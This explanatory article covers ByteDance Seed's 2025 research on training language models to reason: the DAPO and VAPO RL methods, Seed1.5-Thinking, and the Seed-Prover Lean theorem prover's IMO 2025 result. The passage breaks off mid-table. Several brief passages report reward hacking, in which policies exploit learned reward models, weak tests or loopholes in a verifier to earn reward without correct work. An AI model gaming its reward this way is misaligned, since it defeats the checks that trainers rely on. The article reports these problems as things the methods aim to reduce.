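# ByteDance Seed's Reasoning and Mathematics Research: DAPO, VAPO, Seed-Thinking and Seed-Prover

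## What is ByteDance Seed, and what background does its reasoning research need?

ByteDance Seed is the team that researches and builds artificial intelligence models for ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok. During 2025 Seed published a run of work on training language models to reason, with mathematics as the main testing ground. It began with methods for training on contest problems that have a numerical answer, and moved on to a system that writes complete proofs for a computer to check:

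- March 2025: DAPO, a training method that Seed released with its code and data
- April 2025: VAPO, another training method, and Seed1.5-Thinking, a reasoning model
- July 2025: Seed-Prover, a theorem prover that earned a silver-medal score at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO)
- December 2025: Seed-Prover 1.5, its successor

All of this work relies on reinforcement learning (RL), in which a model produces answers, each answer gets a score, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

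### Seed within ByteDance

ByteDance founded Seed in 2023, and the team has laboratories in China, Singapore and the United States, according to Yicai Global's *ByteDance's Seed to Form New Unit to Tackle Advanced AI Risks*. Its fields include language models, generated media, robotics and AI for science. ByteDance already had a research group, AI Lab, founded in 2016, which worked largely on existing products. The company turned to large language models late. Before 2023, only about ten of the roughly 100 people in AI Lab's language group worked on them, according to a December 2026 profile, Leiphone's *29岁曾妍背后，字节正在组建一支怎样的AI军团？*. Seed now has about 1,000 people.

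Seed builds the underlying models, while a separate ByteDance team called Flow builds the apps, including the chatbot Doubao. Seed was first led by Zhu Wenjia, a manager promoted from within ByteDance. Wu Yonghui joined in early 2025 after almost 17 years at Google and took over foundation-model research. By October 2025, Zhu reported to Wu, according to Leiphone. Wu is one of the supervisors credited in *DAPO* (2025), which Seed wrote with researchers from Tsinghua University and the University of Hong Kong.

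Seed's structure has kept changing since the 2025 papers. In August 2026, Seed gathered some of its RL researchers into a department called Horizon RL. In October, Yicai Global reported plans for a department for AI safety and alignment. In November, ByteDance moved the engineers of its cloud model service into Seed, according to DoNews' *字节组织架构新调整*.

### Rewards that a program can compute

RL needs a score, or reward, for every answer. In RL from human feedback, a model trained on people's preferences supplies the reward. RL with verifiable rewards uses an objective check instead. A program compares the final answer with the known one, runs submitted code against test cases, or passes a proof to a proof checker. *Efficient Reasoning via Reward Model* (2025) traces the idea to two 2024 projects, DeepSeekMath and Tulu 3. In March 2026, *Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning* described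 the method as the dominant way to turn a pretrained model into a reasoning model.

DeepSeek, another Chinese AI company, made the approach prominent in January 2025 with its model DeepSeek-R1. That September, *Nature* published an account of the work, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025). DeepSeek applied RL directly to a pretrained base model, without first training it on worked solutions. One rule checked whether the answer was correct, and another checked that the reasoning and the answer were between the required markers. Each training step used 32 questions, with 16 sampled answers to each.

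The resulting model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, improved its score on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) from 15.6% to 77.9% over 10,400 training steps. The AIME has 30 problems a year, all with whole-number answers. Taking the most common of 16 answers to each problem raised the score to 86.7%. The model's written reasoning also grew longer during training, and it began to recheck earlier steps and try other approaches. Researchers call such reasoning a long chain of thought. It can run to thousands of tokens, the word fragments that a language model reads and writes.

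According to the enlarged edition of *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the base model's pretraining data included a great deal of mathematics and code, which let the model produce plausible attempts at problems. RL could then reinforce the better ones. The method depends on this ability, because RL can't reinforce right answers that a model never produces.

Guo and colleagues did not use learned reward models for the reasoning tasks because they had seen policies exploit such models in large-scale training, which is called reward hacking. In RL, the policy is the model being trained, viewed as a rule that assigns a probability to each possible next token. A fixed check is harder to exploit, but it can still be exploited. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of code that passes weak test cases without being correct. In mathematics, a guess or a faulty argument earns the full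 reward if it ends in the right number.

DeepSeek released R1 for anyone to use, but other groups struggled to repeat the training. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a survey of those attempts, attributes the difficulty to implementation details that DeepSeek had not fully released. Hugging Face started *Open R1*, a public project to reproduce the model, to build the "missing pieces". Seed also struggled. Its first run, on a smaller open model, scored 30% on AIME, while DeepSeek had reported 47% from the same starting model. *DAPO* suggests that the R1 paper may have omitted critical training details.

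### PPO and its value model

The algorithm behind both of Seed's training methods is Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which dates from 2017. PPO limits how much a single round of training can gain by changing the policy. For each token in a sampled answer it computes a probability ratio:

$$r_t = \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(o_t \mid q, o_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(o_t \mid q, o_{<t})}$$

Here $q$ is the question, $o_t$ is the token, and $o_{<t}$ is everything the model wrote before it. A ratio of 1.1 means that the token is now 10% more likely than it was when the model wrote the answer. PPO combines the ratio with the token's advantage $A_t$, which measures how much better than expected things went, and adjusts the policy to raise the average of

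$$\min\big(r_t A_t,\ \text{clip}(r_t,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A_t\big).$$

The clip function replaces any ratio outside the range from $1-\varepsilon$ to $1+\varepsilon$ with the nearer end of that range. Suppose $\varepsilon$ is 0.2, a common setting, and a token had a probability of 0.5 before the update. If its advantage is positive, the objective rises until the probability reaches 0.6, then stays flat. If the advantage is negative, the objective rises as the probability falls to 0.4, then stays flat. The objective uses the minimum of the clipped and unclipped terms, so if an update moves the probability in the wrong direction, the gradient still corrects it, even outside the clipping range.

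In the first RL stage of DeepSeek-R1, Guo and colleagues set $\varepsilon$ to 10, which lets a token become eleven times as likely before clipping applies and sets no limit on how much less likely it can become. They warn that a smaller value can cut off the learning signal for many tokens, while a larger one can make training unstable.

To obtain the advantage, PPO normally trains a value model, which predicts at each token the score that the answer will finally get. If $V(s_t)$ is the prediction from the text so far and $R_t$ is any reward received at that point, then

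$$\delta_t = R_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t), \qquad A_t = \sum_{l \ge 0} (\gamma\lambda)^l\,\delta_{t+l}.$$

This calculation is called generalized advantage estimation. The term $\delta_t$ is the prediction error at one token. If the predicted score is 0.3 before a token and 0.5 after it, the error is 0.2 (with $\gamma$, the discount on later rewards, set to 1). The advantage is the sum of this error and all the later ones, and $\lambda$ sets how quickly the later ones lose weight. When $\lambda$ and $\gamma$ are both 1, the sum reduces to the final reward minus the prediction at that token. When $\lambda$ is lower, the final reward has little direct influence on the advantages of early tokens in a long answer, which depend mostly on the value model's predictions.

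Those predictions are hard to get right. The supplement to *DeepSeek-R1* notes that a long chain of thought often revises or contradicts its own beginning, so a partial answer is a poor guide to the final score. The value model is also usually about as large as the policy, which greatly increases the memory and computation needed for training. DeepSeek compared PPO with its own alternative, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), by training a model with 16 billion parameters on a set of mathematics problems. PPO did considerably worse than GRPO with $\lambda$ at the usual 0.95 but came close with $\lambda$ at 1. These results suggest that PPO's drawbacks were the memory, computation and tuning it required, and that the value model could still be made to work.

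### GRPO, with a worked example

GRPO keeps PPO's ratio and clipping but drops the value model. It samples a group of answers to the same question and uses the group itself as the yardstick:

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}{\text{std}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}$$

If 4 of 16 answers to a question are right, and the reward is +1 for a right answer and -1 for a wrong one, the mean reward is (4 - 12)/16 = -0.5 and the standard deviation is about 0.87. Each right answer gets an advantage of 1.5/0.87, or about +1.73, and each wrong answer gets -0.5/0.87, or about -0.58. Training makes the tokens of the 4 right answers more likely and those of the other 12 less likely. The table gives the same calculation for other results.

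| Right answers out of 16 | Mean reward | Standard deviation | Advantage if right | Advantage if wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | -0.88 | 0.48 | +3.87 | -0.26 |
| 4 | -0.50 | 0.87 | +1.73 | -0.58 |
| 12 | +0.50 | 0.87 | +0.58 | -1.73 |
| 16 | +1.00 | 0 | 0 | none wrong |

A rare correct answer to a hard question gets a large weight, as does a rare wrong answer to an easy one. When all 16 answers are right, or all 16 are wrong, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. The formula divides zero by zero in these cases, which software typically avoids by adding a tiny constant to the denominator. The useful questions are therefore those the model gets right only some of the time, and their number changes as the model improves.

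GRPO is simpler, but its training signal is coarser because every token in an answer receives the same advantage, whether it belongs to a useful step or a pointless detour. The standard version also subtracts a penalty when the model drifts from a reference copy of itself. DeepSeek gave that penalty a small weight and replaced the reference copy every 400 training steps.

### From final answers to proofs

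Checking a final answer is easy because the correct one is short and known in advance. DeepSeek's RL data included 26,000 mathematics questions whose answers were numbers, expressions or equations, and the model earned a reward of 1 for matching the reference answer. *DeepSeek-R1* excluded proofs because it is hard to determine whether they are correct. Two valid proofs of the same theorem may share almost no wording, so comparing a proof with a reference proof reveals little about whether it is correct, and one false step can invalidate a long proof that is otherwise sound. Human experts can judge proofs, but far too slowly for training that produces thousands of attempts at a time. A language model can judge them quickly, but using one reintroduces a grader that the policy may learn to fool.

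Lean is a programming language and proof checker that accepts a proof only if every step follows from definitions, axioms and results already proved. The example below proves that $2ab$ is never greater than $a^2 + b^2$. It uses Mathlib, a large library of mathematics that volunteers have written in Lean.

```lean
lemma sq_gap (a b : ℝ) : 0 ≤ (a - b)^2 := sq_nonneg (a - b)
theorem two_mul_le (a b : ℝ) : 2 * a * b ≤ a^2 + b^2 := by
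  nlinarith [sq_gap a b]
```

The first line states and proves a lemma, an intermediate result used to prove the theorem. The lemma is that the square of $a - b$ is at least zero for real numbers $a$ and $b$. Its proof, after the `:=` sign, cites a Mathlib fact about squares. The second line states the theorem. The third calls `nlinarith`, an automatic procedure for inequalities, and passes it the lemma. Multiplying out the square gives $a^2 - 2ab + b^2 \ge 0$, which rearranges to the theorem. If the theorem had $3ab$ in place of $2ab$, it would be false when $a$ and $b$ are both 1, so no proof could exist and Lean would report an error. Because a program checks the proof, the result can serve as a reward, just as a matching answer does.

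Lean checks only the proof. Someone, or some model, must first translate the problem from ordinary language into Lean, a task called formalization, and Lean cannot check whether the translation means what its author intended. Subtraction is a well-known source of errors. For the natural numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on, Lean defines $3 - 5$ as 0, because the type has no negative numbers. A translator who writes $a - b = 0$ to express that two natural numbers are equal has actually written that $a$ is at most $b$, and Lean will accept a correct proof of that weaker statement. A person therefore still needs to read the formal statement behind any claim that a machine has proved a theorem in Lean, though that is usually far less work than checking the proof.

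### How the IMO is scored

The IMO is the best-known contest in which school students must write full proofs. Contestants have four and a half hours on each of two days to solve three problems. Each problem is worth seven points, for a maximum of 42. Graders read solutions written in ordinary mathematical language and give partial credit for real progress, so a contestant can earn a point or two for a useful lemma without finishing the problem. Lean gives no partial credit, so an unfinished proof fails even if it is nearly complete.

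About half of the contestants receive medals, with gold, silver and bronze in a ratio of roughly 1 to 2 to 3, so about one in twelve wins gold. The organizers set the cutoffs after marking. The cutoffs depend on the difficulty of the problems and the strength of the field, so the same total can earn silver one year and gold in another.

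## How do DAPO and VAPO train a model to reason, and how well have their results held up?

DAPO is a version of GRPO that Seed changed to fix several faults in training. Seed's first run used plain GRPO on Qwen2.5-32B, an open 32-billion-parameter base model from Alibaba, and scored a disappointing 30% on AIME 2024. The changes raised the score to 50%. VAPO, which followed a month later, goes back to PPO and its value model, and it reached 60% from the same base model.

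### What DAPO changes in GRPO

The name stands for Decoupled Clip and Dynamic sAmpling Policy Optimization. For each question, the model writes $G$ answers, and training adjusts the model to raise the average of

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{\text{all tokens}}\min\big(rA,\ \text{clip}(r,\,1-\varepsilon_{\text{low}},\,1+\varepsilon_{\text{high}})\,A\big),$$

using only questions that the model answered correctly at least once but not every time. Here $N$ is the total number of tokens in the $G$ answers, and each token's ratio $r$ and advantage $A$ are the same as in GRPO. The formula has no penalty for drifting from a reference copy of the model. *DAPO* explains that a model learning to write long chains of thought moves far from its starting point anyway, so the restriction serves no purpose.

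The higher upper clip counters entropy collapse, in which the model's answers become nearly identical and it stops exploring. With the usual limit of 0.2, a token with a probability of 0.01 can rise only to 0.012 in one round of training. A token at 0.9 has a ceiling of 1.08, which has no effect because a probability can't exceed 1. Training can therefore freely reinforce tokens the model already favors, but can barely promote an unusual token that might start a new line of reasoning. DAPO raises the upper limit to 0.28, so the rare token can reach 0.0128. Ten rounds at the ceiling multiply its probability by about 6 under the old limit and about 12 under the new one. The lower limit stays at 0.2 because a wider one would let training push the probability of unlikely tokens down to zero.

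Dynamic sampling removes questions the model learns nothing from because its answers are all right or all wrong. The number of questions with only right answers grows during training, which would otherwise leave fewer useful questions in each batch and make the updates noisier. DAPO keeps sampling until it has a full batch of 512 questions with mixed results, each with 16 answers. This takes more sampling, but Seed found that total training time barely changed. The longest answers largely determine how long a round takes, and the model needed fewer rounds.

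DAPO's token-level loss gives every token in a group of answers the same weight. GRPO instead averages the loss over the tokens in each answer and then over the answers, so each token in a 10,000-token answer has a tenth of the weight of one in a 1,000-token answer. Under GRPO, the model therefore learns little from good long reasoning, and training barely discourages long stretches of repetition or gibberish.

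Overlong reward shaping concerns answers that hit the length limit before they finish. Marking them wrong can punish sound reasoning for its length. Seed first left these answers out of the training signal, which made training more stable. It then added a length penalty to the correctness reward, which is +1 or -1. The penalty is zero up to 16,384 tokens and grows steadily to 1 over the next 4,096, so an answer of 18,432 tokens loses half a point.

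Seed added the changes one at a time:

| Training method | AIME 2024 score (%) |
|---|---|
| Plain GRPO | 30 |
| + leaving out cut-off answers | 36 |
| + higher upper clip | 38 |
| + graded length penalty | 41 |
| + token-level loss | 42 |
| + dynamic sampling (full DAPO) | 50 |

DeepSeek's comparable run scored 47 and took twice as many training steps. Each gain in the table depends on the changes already in place, so dynamic sampling might not add eight points to plain GRPO.

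Seed released its training code and a set of 17,000 problems, DAPO-Math-17K. All the answers are whole numbers, so a simple rule can check them. Where the original answer had another form, a language model rewrote the question. In one problem, the solver originally had to find the smallest possible value of $x$, which is $11 - 2\sqrt{6}$. In the rewritten version, the solver is told that this value has the form $k - m\sqrt{n}$ and has to find $k + m + n$, which is 19.

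### Why VAPO brings back the value model

A value model can in principle locate the one bad step that ruins an otherwise sound solution, because its predicted score should fall there. GRPO and DAPO don't use a value model, so they can't identify that step. *VAPO* (2025) argues that methods with a value model can therefore reach better results, provided that the value model is trained well. Ordinary PPO failed to train it well. It scored 5 on AIME 2024, and the model's answers shrank until it answered without reasoning.

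Seed had already diagnosed this collapse in *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?* (2025), which introduced VAPO's forerunner, VC-PPO. One cause is that developers usually start the value model from a reward model, which has learned to score finished answers and gives low scores to unfinished ones. The value model's predictions therefore tend to rise as an answer gets longer, and the advantage calculation counts the rise as progress. Value pretraining, which takes 50 steps in VAPO, corrects this before the main training starts. The policy generates answers without being updated, and the value model learns to predict their actual scores.

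The other cause is that the reward signal decays. With $\lambda$ at the usual 0.95, the weight of the final reward is only $0.95^{100}$, or about 0.006, for a token 100 places before the end. In an answer thousands of tokens long, the value model then learns almost entirely from its own flawed predictions. Decoupled advantage estimation trains the value model with $\lambda$ at 1, so it learns from the real final score at every token. The policy trains with a lower $\lambda$, which makes its advantages less noisy and speeds up learning.

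VC-PPO kept the policy's $\lambda$ at 0.95 for all answers. VAPO sets it according to the answer's length $l$:

$$\lambda = 1 - \frac{1}{\alpha l}, \qquad \alpha = 0.05.$$

For an answer of 1,000 tokens, λ is 1 - 1/50, or 0.98. For 10,000 tokens, it is 1 - 1/500, or 0.998. The weights on successive prediction errors add up to roughly $1/(1-\lambda)$, which equals $\alpha l$. A token's advantage therefore depends mainly on the next 50 tokens in the shorter answer and the next 500 in the longer one, which is 5% of the length in each. A fixed λ of 0.95 gives a window of about 20 tokens whatever the length. Even with the new rule, the final reward has almost no direct weight at the start of an answer, so the advantages of early tokens still depend on good predictions from the value model.

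VAPO also borrows DAPO's higher clip and token-level loss. It samples 16 answers to each of 512 questions, where Seed's ordinary PPO run sampled one answer to each of 8,192. An extra term in the objective trains the model to imitate its own correct answers, which are rare on hard questions. To test these seven changes, Seed removed each in turn:

| Version of VAPO | AIME 2024 score (%) |
|---|---|
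| Full VAPO | 60 |
| Without group sampling | 55 |
| Without imitation of correct answers | 54 |
| Without token-level loss | 53 |
| Without higher upper clip | 46 |
| Without length-adaptive $\lambda$ | 45 |
| Without decoupled advantage estimation | 33 |
| Without value pretraining | 11 |

The full method reached 60.4 within 5,000 steps and matched DAPO's score in 60% of DAPO's steps. The drops from removing each of the seven changes separately add up to 123 points, but VAPO gained only 55 over ordinary PPO, so the changes depend on one another. Removing any of the last four in the table puts VAPO below DAPO's 50, so a value model is an advantage only when combined with several other changes. The value model also doesn't account for VAPO's whole lead over DAPO, because VAPO adds an imitation term that DAPO lacks. Unlike *DAPO*, the VAPO paper doesn't link to code or data.

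### Seed1.5-Thinking and its verifiers

Seed combined the two methods to train the model in *Seed1.5-Thinking* (2025). The model has 200 billion parameters but uses only 20 billion for each token, a design called mixture of experts. It first learned from 400,000 example answers. The RL stage then took the value model, its three corrections and the imitation term from VAPO, and dynamic sampling from DAPO. It also used the clipping and token-level loss that both methods share. The training problems included 100,000 mathematics and science questions, programming tasks with tests, and about 10,000 logic puzzles. For tasks such as creative writing, which have no correct answer, a reward model compared pairs of responses.

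A simple rule was enough to grade DAPO's whole-number answers, but this broader collection needed a grader that could treat $2^{19}$ and 524288 as equal. Seed's first grader, Seed-Verifier, is a language model that takes the question, the reference answer and the new answer, then outputs yes or no without reasoning. It gave inconsistent verdicts on equivalent answers in different forms, and the policy could exploit loopholes in it. Seed therefore trained another grader, Seed-Thinking-Verifier, to reason through the comparison before giving a verdict.

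On 456 human-labelled cases, the reasoning verifier was right 99.3% of the time and the older one 82.7%. Seed picked these cases because the older verifier handled them unreliably, so the usual gap is much smaller, and both were right more than 98% of the time on the training examples. Small error rates still matter in RL, because training reinforces any wrong answer that the grader accepts. Seed reports that the reasoning verifier made reward hacking harder, but gives no measurement of this. It judged the benefit to be worth a significant amount of extra computation.

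These were the model's scores in April 2025, in percent:

| Test | Seed1.5-Thinking | DeepSeek-R1 | OpenAI o3-mini | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 86.7 | 79.8 | 87.3 | 92.0 |
| AIME 2025 | 74.0 | 65.0 | 86.5 | 86.7 |
| BeyondAIME | 48.0 | 42.4 | 63.6 | 58.8 |
| Codeforces (best of 8 attempts) | 55.0 | 45.0 | 67.5 | 56.3 |

BeyondAIME is Seed's own test. It has 100 new problems with whole-number answers, each at least as hard as the hardest on the AIME. Seed built it because AIME 2024 no longer separated the best models, and the results bear this out. Seed1.5-Thinking was level with o3-mini on AIME 2024 but trailed it by 12.5 points on AIME 2025 and by 15.6 on BeyondAIME. (The paper's text describes the BeyondAIME gap as one to o3, but its score table lists o3-mini.)

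### How strong is Seed's evidence?

AIME 2024 is also the test behind the main claims for DAPO and VAPO. It has 30 problems worth about 3.3 points each, so VAPO's ten-point lead amounts to about three problems. Seed averaged 32 attempts at each problem, which reduces the effect of chance in individual attempts but doesn't show how the methods would do on different problems. Each VAPO score is also the highest its training run reached on AIME itself, which inflates the results somewhat.

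*Seed1.5-Thinking* reports that RL runs often crash, especially when the model has had no supervised training first, and that two runs can differ by as much as 10 points, which is the size of VAPO's lead over DAPO. However, three separate VAPO runs all peaked between 60 and 61, so its score was probably not a fluke. Seed reports no repeat runs for DAPO's score of 50 or for the removal tests. In those tests, the losses of 49 and 27 points are too large to dismiss as noise, but the losses of 5 to 7 points could easily be noise.

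Seed also compared the two methods on an internal mixture-of-experts model with 150 billion parameters. VAPO scored 79 and DAPO 73 after a limited number of steps. Because VAPO also led on this larger model with a different design, the case for it is stronger than the Qwen result alone would make it, although Seed ran both comparisons itself.

### What later researchers kept and questioned

DAPO became a common starting point for other work. *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?* (2026) uses it as the default RL method and keeps the 0.28 clip, dynamic sampling and token-level loss, but replaces the length penalty with a plain right-or-wrong reward. Gan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Hard Prompts*, describe DAPO as one of the most popular variants of GRPO. They trained two smaller base models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, on Seed's released problems and tested them on seven mathematics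 benchmarks. DAPO averaged 34.6% against GRPO's 33.7% with Qwen3-4B, and 41.5% against 37.7% with Qwen3-8B.

DAPO's advantage carried over but was far smaller than the 20 points Seed reported. Shorter answers may partly explain the difference, because two of DAPO's four changes fix problems with long answers, and Gan and colleagues limited answers to about 4,000 tokens, a fifth of Seed's limit.

The most detailed test of the separate techniques comes from a team based largely at Alibaba. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Part I: Tricks or Traps?*, ran them in a single framework on Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. They used both base versions and "aligned" versions, which had already had further training after pretraining. Most techniques worked only in some settings:

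- The higher clip helped aligned models but did little for base models, and sometimes hurt them. The best value was 0.28 for the larger aligned model and 0.32, the highest value tested, for the smaller one.
- Token-level loss helped base models, while GRPO's averaging by answer usually worked better on aligned ones.
- Leaving out cut-off answers helped when the limit was 8,000 tokens but made little difference at 20,000.

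The finding on clipping seems to conflict with Seed's, since VAPO, run on a base model, scored 14 points lower without the higher clip. But Seed's model was at least four times as large, and the data differed. Liu and colleagues do support Seed's account of the mechanism. With the limit at 0.2, clipping mostly affected words such as "therefore" and "but", which often begin a new step in an argument. At 0.28, it shifted to common words such as "is" and "the".

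They also built a simpler method, Lite PPO, which has no value model. It keeps token-level loss and computes advantages using the standard deviation of the whole batch instead of each group's. It beat DAPO on the base models, so some of DAPO's parts may be unnecessary for them. All the experiments used one family of models, and the team warns that others may behave differently.

Dynamic sampling has had the most mixed reception. In *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO*, Lian (2025) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on Countdown, a puzzle in which the solver combines given numbers to reach a target. Dynamic sampling did not improve accuracy and added over 25% to the time per step. DAPO without it did best or tied for best on four general tests, scoring 53.3% on grade-school mathematics against 50.8% for GRPO and 50.3% for PPO. Lian suggests that dynamic sampling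 can remove the correct answers to a question and leave only inferior ones. That doesn't match Seed's published rule, which discards a question only when all its answers are right or all are wrong. Lian may have tested a different version of the technique, or the explanation may be wrong.

Gan and colleagues object that dynamic sampling makes poor use of rare correct answers. If the model has a 10% chance of answering a question correctly and writes 16 answers, filtering raises the average penalty on a wrong answer by 26% but barely changes the average bonus for a right one. Their remedy, which doubles the advantage of correct answers when fewer than half of the answers to a question are right, raised the average score by about five points on both models. This gain is better evidence for the remedy than for the theory behind it. The average penalty rises only because filtering removes all-wrong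 groups, where every advantage was zero. The advantages in the remaining groups are exactly what GRPO would have computed.

Another complaint, made in *Difficulty-Estimated Policy Optimization* (2026), is that refinements such as DAPO's do not reduce the computation needed to generate answers. The paper proposes filtering questions before the model attempts them. Other researchers have replaced the clipping rule. The successors listed in *Shattering the Autoregressive Curse* (2026) include GSPO, which computes one probability ratio for the whole answer, and SAPO, which replaces the sharp cutoff with a gradual one. In the tests by Gan and colleagues, the average scores of GSPO and DAPO were within half a point of each other.

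VAPO's critics have offered less evidence. In *Towards Analyzing and Understanding the Limitations of VAPO*, Shao, Cheng and colleagues (2025) ask whether the value model can judge unfamiliar kinds of reasoning, whether the length rule is optimal or just well tuned, and how seven changes interact. These are reasonable questions, but the paper has no experiments or proofs. It also misstates both methods' full names and wrongly describes DAPO as a way of training on human preferences.

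Other experiments have found mixed results for value models. In *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* (2026), PPO and GRPO earned nearly equal rewards on Countdown, 0.567 and 0.575, with a 3-billion-parameter model. *How to Train Your Deep Research Agent?* (2026) compared the two methods on models that search for information before answering. PPO trained stably where GRPO often collapsed, but PPO's value model was biased and failed to discourage redundant searches. Neither paper's comparison included VAPO, whose value pretraining and decoupled estimation are meant to reduce this kind of bias.

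## How does Seed-Prover prove theorems, and what did it achieve at IMO 2025?

Seed-Prover is a language model that Seed trained to write proofs in Lean. It breaks a hard theorem into lemmas, proves them separately and keeps the proved ones for later attempts. With a separate system for geometry, it earned 30 of 42 points on the 2025 IMO problems, enough for a silver medal.

### Proving lemmas first

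*Seed-Prover* (2025) divides earlier Lean provers into two types. Step-level provers write one line, read Lean's response and write the next. Whole-proof provers write a complete proof at once, which allows long reasoning but usually gives them no feedback along the way. Seed-Prover writes whole proofs and then revises them using Lean's error messages.

Seed-Prover also states and proves lemmas before the main theorem. If its proof of the theorem fails, the next attempt can start from the lemmas already proved. For each hard problem, it keeps a pool of lemmas with their proofs, their difficulty and the other lemmas they depend on. A proof can combine lemmas from attempts that used quite different approaches.

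Some lemmas come from a module called the proposer, which takes the problem and generates 10 to 50 properties that might hold. For example, if the problem is to find an unknown function, these might include that the function is periodic or that it never takes the same value twice. Proposing such properties doesn't require a plan for the whole solution, so they can help with problems that the model can't solve in ordinary language.

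Seed trained the model with RL based on VAPO. The reward was 1 if Lean accepted the proof and 0 otherwise, with a penalty for skipping the lemmas. Seed left out problems that the model already proved more than a quarter of the time, a stricter filter than DAPO's. When a problem was too hard to prove in one pass, the proposer wrote easier variants of it.

The prompts were also more varied than those of DeepSeek-Prover-V2 and Kimina-Prover, two earlier provers that saw only the formal statement during RL. Seed randomly added hints and proofs in ordinary language, proved and failed lemmas, summaries of earlier attempts, and Lean's error messages. This taught the model to use the kinds of material it would meet during a long search. Seed did not publish the model's size or any tests of how much each of these choices helped.

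### Three levels of search

Seed-Prover can spend from an hour to several days on a problem. In the light setting, it makes 8 to 16 attempts and revises each up to 8 to 16 times, producing roughly 64 to 256 proofs in one or two hours. Some revisions only fix Lean syntax, while others replace the whole argument. The model proved Problem 2 of the 2022 IMO in this setting. Without revisions, the same problem took up to 8,192 separate attempts.

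In the medium setting, an outer loop revises the main proof, as in the light setting, and an inner loop works on difficult lemmas. When the outer loop produces a lemma that it can't prove, the inner loop makes 8 attempts at that lemma alone and revises each up to 8 times. Any lemma proved this way goes into the prompt for the next revision of the main proof. A run takes hours or days, and the finished proof can exceed 1,000 lines.

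The heavy setting explores more widely. The proposer generates about 5,000 conjectures, and the model tries to prove or disprove each one in the light setting. At 64 to 256 attempts per conjecture, a single problem could involve 320,000 to 1.3 million attempts. Proved conjectures join the lemma pool and lead to new conjectures.

After several days, the pool holds thousands of facts. The system discards lemmas with very short proofs and those that a language model judges irrelevant. It ranks the rest partly by how often the model proved them, favoring those it rarely proved because they often turned out to be crucial. It then uses a few hundred of the best in a final run in the medium setting.

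Part of this strategy came from Delta-Prover, another Seed project, which puts a similar loop around an existing general-purpose language model. Seed's researchers told Rute (2025, *Delta Prover*) that Seed-Prover extends Delta-Prover's search strategy and combines it with a specially trained model.

### Seed-Geometry

Lean had too little support for olympiad geometry, so Seed built a separate system, Seed-Geometry. Many geometry proofs need an auxiliary construction, which is a point, line or circle that the problem doesn't mention. For instance, to prove that a triangle with two equal sides has two equal angles, one can join the top corner to the midpoint of the base. This line splits the triangle into two smaller triangles with matching sides, so their angles match too.

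In Seed-Geometry, a language model proposes the constructions. A rule engine then derives facts from the diagram until its rules produce no new ones. If those facts include the one to be proved, the problem is solved. Otherwise, the system keeps the constructions the model rated most probable and adds another element to each.

The rule engine also produced the training data. It used statistics from more than 20 years of olympiads to generate over 230 million different problems that need auxiliary constructions. The engine traced each derived fact back to the facts it depended on, which separated the elements of the problem from the auxiliary ones used only in the proof. Seed rewrote the engine of an earlier system, TongGeometry, in a faster programming language and made it about 100 times as fast.

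Seed also trained a value model to estimate how many steps remained, but dropped it because its errors were large enough to harm the search.

Seed-Geometry solved 43 problems in IMO-AG-50, a set of IMO geometry problems from 2000 to 2024. Google DeepMind's AlphaGeometry 2 had solved 42. On 39 harder problems that had been candidates for the IMO, Seed-Geometry solved 22 and AlphaGeometry 2 solved 19. However, AlphaGeometry 2 has no reported result for ten of the 39, and Seed-Geometry solved at least three of those, so it did no better than AlphaGeometry 2 on the 29 problems with results for both. These results put the two systems about level, although Seed describes its own as the new state of the art.

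### The result at IMO 2025

ByteDance took part in IMO 2025 by official invitation. Contestants sat the two papers on 15 and 16 July, and Seed had to submit its proofs by 18 July. ByteDance Seed (2025) announced a certified score of 30 points. The cutoffs were 35 for gold, 28 for silver and 19 for bronze, according to the British Mathematical Olympiad's *IMO 2025 results* (2025).

The table shows the points for each of the six problems. The difficulty ratings are for human contestants and come from Evan Chen, the US team's coach, as listed in Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025).

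| Problem | Subject | Difficulty | Certified score | Search time | Length of proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Combinatorics | 5 | 2 | Four more days after the contest | 4,000 lines |
| 2 | Geometry | 20 | 7 | 2 seconds | Not in Lean |
| 3 | Number theory | 25 | 7 | 3 days | 2,000 lines |
| 4 | Number theory | 15 | 7 | 3 days | 4,000 lines |
| 5 | Combinatorics and algebra | 15 | 7 | 1 day | Not given |
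| 6 | Combinatorics | 50 | 0 | Not given | No proof |

By the deadline, Seed-Prover had found the right construction for Problem 1 but had no proof, which presumably explains the two points. It finished the proof later, and the abstract of *Seed-Prover* counts the problem in its result of five out of six. The paper's results table gives both totals, four solved in the contest and five "post-competition". Five full solutions would have earned 35 points and a gold medal, but the IMO certified only four. Seed's next prover, released in December 2025, proved the same five problems within 16.5 hours.

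How hard a problem was for people did not reliably predict how hard it was for Seed-Prover. Problem 1 was the easiest on Chen's scale but took Seed-Prover the longest. Problems 4 and 5 have the same rating, but Seed-Prover needed three days on its heavy setting to solve Problem 4 and only one day on its medium setting to solve Problem 5.

Human experts translated the official wording of every problem into a formal statement for Seed-Prover. If a problem asked for an answer, the formal statement had to contain it. Myers (2025) noted in *IMO 2025 problem statements* that all five problems outside geometry asked for an answer. Seed's general reasoning model, Seed1.6-Thinking, proposed the answers, so people didn't have to solve the problems first. Seed then ran the medium and heavy settings in parallel on Problems 1, 3, 4 and 5. It reports no search for a proof of Problem 6.

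### Proofs in Lean and in ordinary language

Models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each scored 35 points at IMO 2025, working from the official problems and writing their proofs in ordinary language. They were the first AI systems to reach the gold threshold, according to Reuters' *Google clinches milestone gold at global math competition* (2025).

| System | Year | Points | Form of the problems | Time |
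|---|---|---|---|---|
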